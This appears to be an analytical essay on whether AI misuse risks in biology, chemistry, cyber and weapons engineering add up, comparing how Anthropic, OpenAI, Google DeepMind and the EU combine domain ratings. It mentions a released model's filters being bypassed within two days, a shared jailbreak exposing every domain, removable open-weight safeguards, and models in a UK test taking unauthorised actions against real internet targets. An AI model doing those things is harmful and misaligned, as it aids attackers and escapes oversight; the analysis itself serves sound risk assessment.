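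An increase in the number of attempts adds more expected harm when attackers are also more capable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their chance of success and their severity. It concludes that more wars outside great-power rivalry would probably raise the expected harm. The evidence is strongest for a higher chance of success, and smaller or less certain increases in the other two factors compound the effect. If all three rose by 20 per cent, for example, expected harm would rise by 73 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the increases were simply added.

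When different domains raise different factors, the increases compound, so the total risk exceeds the sum of the risks from each domain. For example, a spectacular drone attack might bring recruits to a group that the assistant was also helping with chemistry. AI might also help attackers coordinate, which could raise all three factors. This is the most uncertain part of the analysis, and the paper's judgement on it is low-confidence.

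### Attacks that help each other

Someone could disable a hospital's computers while an accomplice released a poison nearby. Suppose the release alone would kill 1,000 people, the hack alone would kill 20, and the two together would kill 1,500. The extra 480 deaths make the attack superadditive, and they occur only if the attackers can do both. If the attackers need the assistant's help for each part, neither the chemistry team nor the cyber team will account for those deaths if each tests only its own field.

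There is better evidence for the separate parts than for the combination. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales illustrates how costly cyberattacks can be with WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Bales also suggests that hackers could spread dangerous weapons by stealing the knowledge needed to make them. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report did something close to this when they stole drone designs, but that helped a state improve a weapon over time. Nobody has publicly documented a terrorist group timing a cyberattack to hamper the response to a chemical or biological release.

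Even if such attacks are possible, they will raise the average only slightly unless they are common. If one release in 20 came with a hack, the extra deaths would average 24 per release, or 2.4 per cent. A combined plot is also harder to carry out. If each part has a 10 per cent chance of working and the parts are independent, both will work only 1 per cent of the time. A combined plot usually takes more people, who have to keep the secret and act on schedule. States and large organisations are best placed to manage that. AI agents might eventually let a small cell do the same, at least for the part done on a computer.

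### Overstretched defences

Two attacks can cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone, even if the attackers do not cooperate. Suppose a city has 1,000 spare hospital beds and two unrelated attacks each send 800 people to hospital. If the attacks happen a year apart, everyone gets a bed, but if they happen in the same week, 600 people do not.

Bales applies this reasoning to AI as a whole. In a "polycrisis", several kinds of harm interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. This could happen if responding to some harms uses up the capacity to deal with others. During the worst periods of COVID-19, for example, Britain's health system had little spare capacity. Repeated disasters can also cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well.

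Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse. He accepts in a footnote that other interactions could reduce the harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents different kinds of damage. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect superadditive effects in a bad scenario, but it can't show whether the harmful interactions are larger on average than the helpful ones.

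Rare attacks will seldom coincide by chance if each strains hospitals for only a month. If attacks are independent and there is one other per decade on average, a given attack has a less than 2 per cent chance of overlapping with another. The chance rises to 15 per cent with one other attack a year and 81 per cent with ten. A pandemic is more likely to overlap with other attacks because it can last for years. If it strained hospitals for two years and other attacks happened once a year on average, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one during that time.

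Investigators may become overloaded sooner than hospitals, because they must also pursue plots that would have failed anyway. Suppose a counterterrorism unit can follow 50 serious leads a month, and an assistant's help in any one domain would produce 30. The unit could handle any one domain, but four would produce 120 leads and 70 would go unfollowed. More plots would then succeed in every domain. This assumes that each domain's leads come from different people. If the same 30 people were switching between weapons, the unit would still have only 30 suspects. A shared pool of attackers therefore limits this effect as well as the number of attacks.

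Defences are also only partly shared. A surge of hacking need not delay the diagnosis of a new disease, because different specialists handle each problem. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that cyber responders were under strain during a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into fixing the flaws. The strain fell on specialists who would have had little to do with a biological attack.

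A large attack would probably also prompt governments to try to prevent another. Breaking Defense warns that AI companies could face mandatory surveillance of users, regulation of safety filters and limits on distributing models. The article presents these measures as a danger to American AI development, but they could also make later attacks harder in several domains at once. Overstretched defences can therefore push the total above the sum over a few weeks, but the response to a first attack could bring it back below the sum over several years.

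### When one failure exposes every domain

A general assistant's safeguards can fail in several domains at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strict filters on most messages about chemistry, biology and hacking. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, within two days the model complied with a researcher's requests about explosives and dangerous chemistry. The US government then demanded that Anthropic stop providing the model to foreign nationals, and the company took it offline.

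Suppose that the safeguards in each of the four domains have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that a failure in one domain leads to ten attacks. The table compares the total when the domains fail separately with the total when a single failure exposes all four.

| | Safeguards fail separately | One failure exposes all four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failure in a year | 34% | 10% |
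| Chance that all four fail in the same year | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average attacks per year, if each domain has different attackers | 4 | 4 |
| Average attacks per year, if the same ten people are behind every domain | 3.4 | 1 |

When each domain has different attackers, a common failure does not by itself raise the average number of attacks, which is four a year whether the domains fail separately or together. It gathers the attacks into fewer but much worse years. A year with 40 attacks becomes a thousand times as likely, while the chance of a year with none rises from 66 to 90 per cent. Statisticians call this a fatter tail, and it matters to a board that fears a single ruinous year.

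With shared attackers, a common failure lowers the average, because separate failures would give them an opportunity in more years.

Clustering can raise expected harm when defences are overstretched. Suppose each domain has different attackers and every attack after the twentieth in a year does twice as much damage. With separate failures, there are rarely more than twenty attacks in a year, so average damage stays close to that of four ordinary attacks. With a common failure, it rises to the equivalent of six.

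A common weakness may also make failure more likely. In the table, each domain always has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed. But if a trick found while asking about chemistry also unlocks biology, hacking and weapons engineering, each domain is only as safe as the weakest one. Four independent ways to break in, each with a 10 per cent chance of working in a given year, would expose everything in 34 per cent of years. With different attackers in each domain, the average would rise from four attacks a year to almost 14, which is superadditive. The company can reduce this effect by building separate safeguards for each domain, so that a trick that defeats one does not defeat them all.

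A developer can withdraw or repair a model that it runs on its own servers, but it has less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can bypass their built-in safeguards, including by training them further. Poor safeguards are also common. Three in five AI models failed when the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested them, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

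The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Juelich and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions, and its thresholds for a major event match those in California's SB 53. Casper predicted in a *Harvard Gazette* interview (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*) that the first such event would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

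That prediction is about which model attackers will use, so even if it comes true, it will not show whether risks add up across domains. It does make failures shared across domains more relevant, because a model with poor safeguards in one domain may well have poor safeguards in the others. It also limits what the company's board can learn from testing its own assistant, since attackers may use a less protected model instead.

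## How AI developers, regulators and researchers combine the domains

Real developers are in much the same position as the imaginary board. They divide a model's dangers into categories, assess each one separately and then decide what to do with the whole model. They have published a lot about how they assess the categories but very little about how they use those assessments to reach a decision.

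### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess every threat on the company's list and then give an "overall risk assessment". The policy doesn't specify a method for the overall assessment. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current in early December.

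The February 2026 report covered four categories and rated each in words. The August column in the table comes from a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026).

| Category | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
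| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Above February's rating, but no higher than low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The commentary describes the rating for automated research as unchanged, which doesn't match the "very low" of February.

Anthropic uses expected damages to choose which threats to study, but never adds them up across the four categories. In the February report's overall assessment, Anthropic repeats that each threat's risk is low and concludes that the benefits of its work justify continuing. Provided that the categories don't make each other worse, treating "each is low" as "the total is low" understates the total by at most a factor of four, because four risks that are each below some level add up to less than four times that level.

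Anthropic measures sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of other catastrophes. If sabotage made those catastrophes 50 per cent more likely, Anthropic reasons, its expected harm would be about half of theirs. Suppose the other catastrophes would cause 100 expected deaths without sabotage. Sabotage then adds 50, for a total of 150. But if the estimate for the other catastrophes were 150 because it already included the effect of sabotage, adding another 50 would count that effect twice. Anthropic also warns in its policy that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. In February it called this acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its overall verdict. Anthropic therefore recognises that the total risk could exceed the sum of the separate risks, but it has not estimated by how much.

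The risks in the two weapons categories are easier to add because an attacker will usually belong to only one of them. One covers individuals and small groups with few resources who use known weapons, and the other covers better-funded teams, perhaps with expert help, that develop new ones. Separate categories for biology and chemistry would overlap much more, since many of the plotters in the Maryland databases considered both.

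Neither report has a category for cyber misuse, so any total built from the ratings would leave it out. Anthropic chooses its priority threats mainly by their likelihood and potential damage, and by whether AI plays a clear role. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

Although cyber is left out of the ratings, Anthropic reports cases of malicious hacking separately. According to *Reading It For The Cybers*, the company also withheld Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It later released Fable 5, the same model with broader filters.

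Hacking during a test was the main reason Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" in August, although it thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low". In July the UK AI Security Institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Misalignment is a sensible category for attacks that nobody authorised, but the ratings have no category for the same attacks when a criminal directs the model to carry them out.

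For misalignment, the August report does contain a sum. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. The main part of the argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and limited to certain contexts. For each kind,

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

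The three results can be added without double counting because each instance of misalignment belongs to exactly one kind. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an "accounting identity" but doubts that anyone can estimate its terms. That doubt is fair, but for the misuse categories even the identity doesn't hold. To make it hold, Anthropic would have to sort attackers by the attack they eventually carry out, so that each attack was counted once.

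Anthropic's policy contains another way to avoid double counting. For models that can automate research, it recommends that developers argue that no user or team will become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard covers each user or team's risk of causing harm with any weapon, so a person who could cause harm in four domains counts only once. A company could meet it only by considering all the domains together. For less capable models, the policy applies a similar standard to small groups, but only for chemical and biological weapons.

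### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI used an explicit rule for combining categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's overall score was the highest of the four. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so its overall score was medium. A model rated medium in all four categories would have received the same overall score.

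Using the highest category score as the overall score is correct if the potential attackers in every domain are the same people and they always choose the deadliest weapon available. OpenAI did not justify the rule this way, and probably just meant it to stop a release if any single category was too dangerous. Under the rule, it could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards.

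When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped the overall score, which was the highest score in any category. It kept two thresholds, high and critical, and applied them separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The old and new rules combine domains in almost the same way. If every category has the same limit, checking the highest score gives the same result as checking each one. The only difference is that separate limits let a company make some stricter than others.

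Under either version, a single category can delay a model's release, even if the results in another category, such as biology, are good. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, also sets separate limits, called "critical capability levels", in fields such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and machine learning research. A model that reaches a level in one field triggers a response for that field, and the framework has no overall score.

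Separate thresholds can miss a plot that needs several kinds of help. A model that falls just short of the thresholds for chemistry and cyber triggers no response, even if the two abilities together would let someone carry out an attack that neither would allow alone. These frameworks have no threshold for help with conventional bombs or drones, so that help doesn't count towards the decision however much it improves.

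### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union asks companies to consider the risks together as well as separately. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign must identify a model's "systemic risks", analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies estimate the probability and severity of every risk and compare the results with tiers they set in advance.

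Measure 4.1 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires companies to explain and justify how they decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The Code doesn't tell them how to calculate the overall risk. One company could add its estimates, another could take the highest, and a third could argue informally that several small risks remain small together.

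The tiers are hard to add across domains because companies define them mainly by what a model can do. The second tier in biology and the first in cyber have no common unit, so summing their numbers is meaningless. To get a total, a company would have to estimate the expected harm at each tier, which requires the same information about attackers that the board lacks.

The Code's list of risks avoids some double counting by grouping chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading and putting cyberattacks under another. Adding the risks from these two headings is safest because few hackers would use such weapons. A company could therefore analyse all the weapons together, using one model of attackers' choices, and then add the cyber figure with little error. If it used a separate team for each weapon and added their results, it would reintroduce the double counting.

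### Whether the nine cyber models can be added

Researchers have gone further than companies in putting numbers on misuse, though mostly within one domain. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of cyberattack. They define each one partly by the attackers' ability. One scenario, for example, involves ransomware and another the disruption of infrastructure by more capable attackers. In simplified form, the calculation for each scenario is

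expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. The results suggest that the AI available at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

The figures for all nine scenarios are in dollars a year, which makes them easy to add. The same criminals may appear in several scenarios, but this does not necessarily make the total wrong. Suppose a gang can make 12 attacks a year and makes six with ransomware and six to steal data. Both models include the gang, but each counts only six attacks, so the sum of 12 is correct.

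Whether the scenarios can be added depends on why AI raises the number of attempts. If AI halves the work in every attack, the gang can make 12 of each kind, and the sum of 24 is right. Suppose instead that AI makes attacks more profitable but no faster. Ransomware experts might expect the gang to shift its effort and make nine ransomware attacks, while data-theft experts expect it to make nine thefts. The sum is then 18, but the gang has time for only 12. The scenarios therefore become easier to add when AI saves labour, and harder when it only changes what attackers prefer.

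The researchers tie all nine models to scores on the same two tests of hacking ability, so the models, unlike the board's four reports, can describe a world in which one assistant helps with every scenario. Someone adding the results would still have to check that the attackers could make all the attempts in one working year. That check depends on the numbers of attackers and attempts, and the experts disagreed much more about those numbers than about the chances of success.

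Even a correct sum would leave out some cyber risk, because the scenarios are meant to be representative and don't cover every kind of attack. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact figures to make decisions for now.

Some hope that regulators will eventually limit the expected harm from AI, as they do in older dangerous industries. In nuclear power, analysts add the frequencies of different accident sequences to estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged, and regulators can compare that total with a safety goal. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a similar method. Assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of many separate risks, and a software tool combines these estimates in a report card that includes aggregated figures.

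A total of this kind is more useful than a limit on each scenario, because a model could fall just under the limit in nine scenarios. But the nuclear method relies on the accident sequences being separate, and on the frequencies of the others staying the same when engineers fix one. Attackers may switch methods when a company blocks one, so an AI assessment has to recalculate the other risks before adding them.

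### Why the MIT survey's probabilities do not add up

For MIT's 2026 survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, which extend well beyond misuse. They used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. The experts' average estimates put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, if governments and companies add no further safeguards. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms.

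Adding a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of 18 areas gives 180 per cent. This could be an expected number, meaning that on average at least 1.8 of the 18 areas would have a catastrophe. It cannot be a probability, because probabilities don't exceed 100 per cent, and it is not the number of catastrophes, because one event can belong to several areas.

The list makes such overlaps likely. One area covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and another covers dangerous capabilities in AI systems, which one expert said have the potential for "catastrophic misuse". An epidemic that someone started with an AI's help could count under both. Another area, competition between developers, is partly a cause of the rest. If competition led a company to release an unsafe model and a terrorist used it in an attack, that attack could count under all three areas.

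Treating the areas as independent gives a valid probability, but it may be inaccurate. If each of 18 independent areas had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If the same event always caused the catastrophes in all 18, the chance would be 10 per cent. The averages alone are consistent with anything from 10 to 100 per cent.

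Disagreement between experts also affects the combined estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the experts give each of 18 independent areas a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the other half give each area no chance. The average for each area is 10 per cent, and combining those averages gives an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. But the first group would put that chance at 98 per cent and the second at zero, which averages to 49 per cent. To find the right figure, researchers would have to ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe across all the areas.

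MIT notes that most established risk-management systems would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If regulators applied that limit to each area separately, 24 areas could each have a 9 per cent chance and still meet it. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 90 per cent. Separate limits therefore become less protective as the number of areas grows, unless regulators lower them to compensate.

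The survey's main limitation for the board is that it groups biological, chemical, conventional and cyber attacks into one area. The experts gave a single answer for all four, so the survey provides no evidence about whether those risks add up.

### The rules compared

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the four teams report stand-alone increases in expected deaths per year of 60 for biology, 30 for chemistry, 20 for engineering and 10 for cyber. The highest is 60 and the sum is 120. The board has decided not to release the assistant if the true joint increase is above 100.

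| How attackers behave | True joint increase | Highest category (60) | Sum (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain has different attackers | 120 | Half the true figure | Correct |
| The same people attack in every domain and always use the deadliest weapon available | 60 | Correct | Twice the true figure |
| The same people attack in every domain and choose a weapon at random | 30 | Twice the true figure | Four times the true figure |
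| Each domain has different attackers, and combined plots kill another 60 people | 180 | A third of the true figure | Two-thirds of the true figure |

A board that looked only at the highest category would release the assistant in all four cases, including the two where the true increase is above the board's limit. A board that used the sum would never release it, even when the true increase is 30. The reports are identical in all four cases, so the board cannot tell from them which rule is right.

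Separate limits produce no total to compare. If the board sets a limit of 70 for each domain, the assistant passes in all four cases. An assistant with an increase of 70 in every domain would also pass, although that would mean 280 expected deaths if the attackers were different people. To guarantee a total below 100 in that situation, the four limits must add up to less than 100. They are then as strict as a limit on the sum, and may block an assistant whose real risk is much smaller than the sum because its domains share attackers. Even these stricter limits don't guarantee protection against combined plots.

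The rules also respond differently when a model improves. Suppose a new version raises the cyber figure from 10 to 50. Biology is still the highest category, so an overall score set by the highest category doesn't change, while the sum rises by 40. A rise of 40 is correct if each domain has different attackers. If the same people choose among the domains at random, the true increase grows by only 10, from 30 to 40.

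A company can change its result by redrawing the categories. Splitting biology into viruses and bacteria inflates the sum if the same people would use either. If different people would use each, the sum stays at 120, but the two new teams each report 30, so the highest category falls from 60 to 30 although the danger is the same. In that case, giving each new category the full limit of 70 also loosens the separate limits, because the total for biology could reach 140.

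A mixed rule fits the evidence on attackers better than any of these. The board could group the domains that probably share attackers, take the highest figure in each group and add those figures. With biology, chemistry and engineering in one group and cyber in another, this gives 60 + 10 = 70. That total would be exactly right if the first group's attackers always used the deadliest weapon and none of them were hackers. It would be too low if many attackers were specialists or combined their skills. The board would also have to defend its grouping, but that is easier than estimating all 16 combinations of domains.

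### The practical case for keeping domains separate

Developers have good reasons to assess domains separately even if they want an estimate of total risk. Each domain needs its own specialists and tests. In February Anthropic argued that focusing on a few threats produces better safeguards than spreading its effort over many, and that the resulting methods often apply more widely.

Rating each domain separately also makes it easier to see what to fix. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also downgraded the safety rating it had given itself in February. That rating concerned known chemical and biological weapons, so readers could connect the failure to the risk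 it affected, which would have been much harder to do from a small change in a single total.

A total can also hide changes in the domains that people understand best. If a new model doubled the expected deaths from cyberattacks from 100 to 200 a year, the increase would be too small to notice given the uncertainty in an estimate like Righetti's for epidemics, but hospitals and software companies would still want to know about it. Adding cyber damage to deaths also requires the company to put a price on a life, because most estimates of cyber damage are in money.

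The strongest practical argument for separate limits is that a single limit on the total would let a company tighten its safeguards against hacking and relax those for biology in return. If the company's estimates were accurate, nobody would be worse off on average. But its estimate for biology could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten, so it would be exchanging a risk it understands for one it doesn't. Separate limits prevent this exchange without anyone having to know how attackers choose between domains.

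This reasoning applies to tests and limits more than to monitoring. *Reading It For The Cybers* reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a weapons project can look harmless when each request is viewed alone. The same records could show that one account had asked about toxins one week and explosives the next. Two teams that each monitored a single domain might both dismiss that user as a failed amateur.
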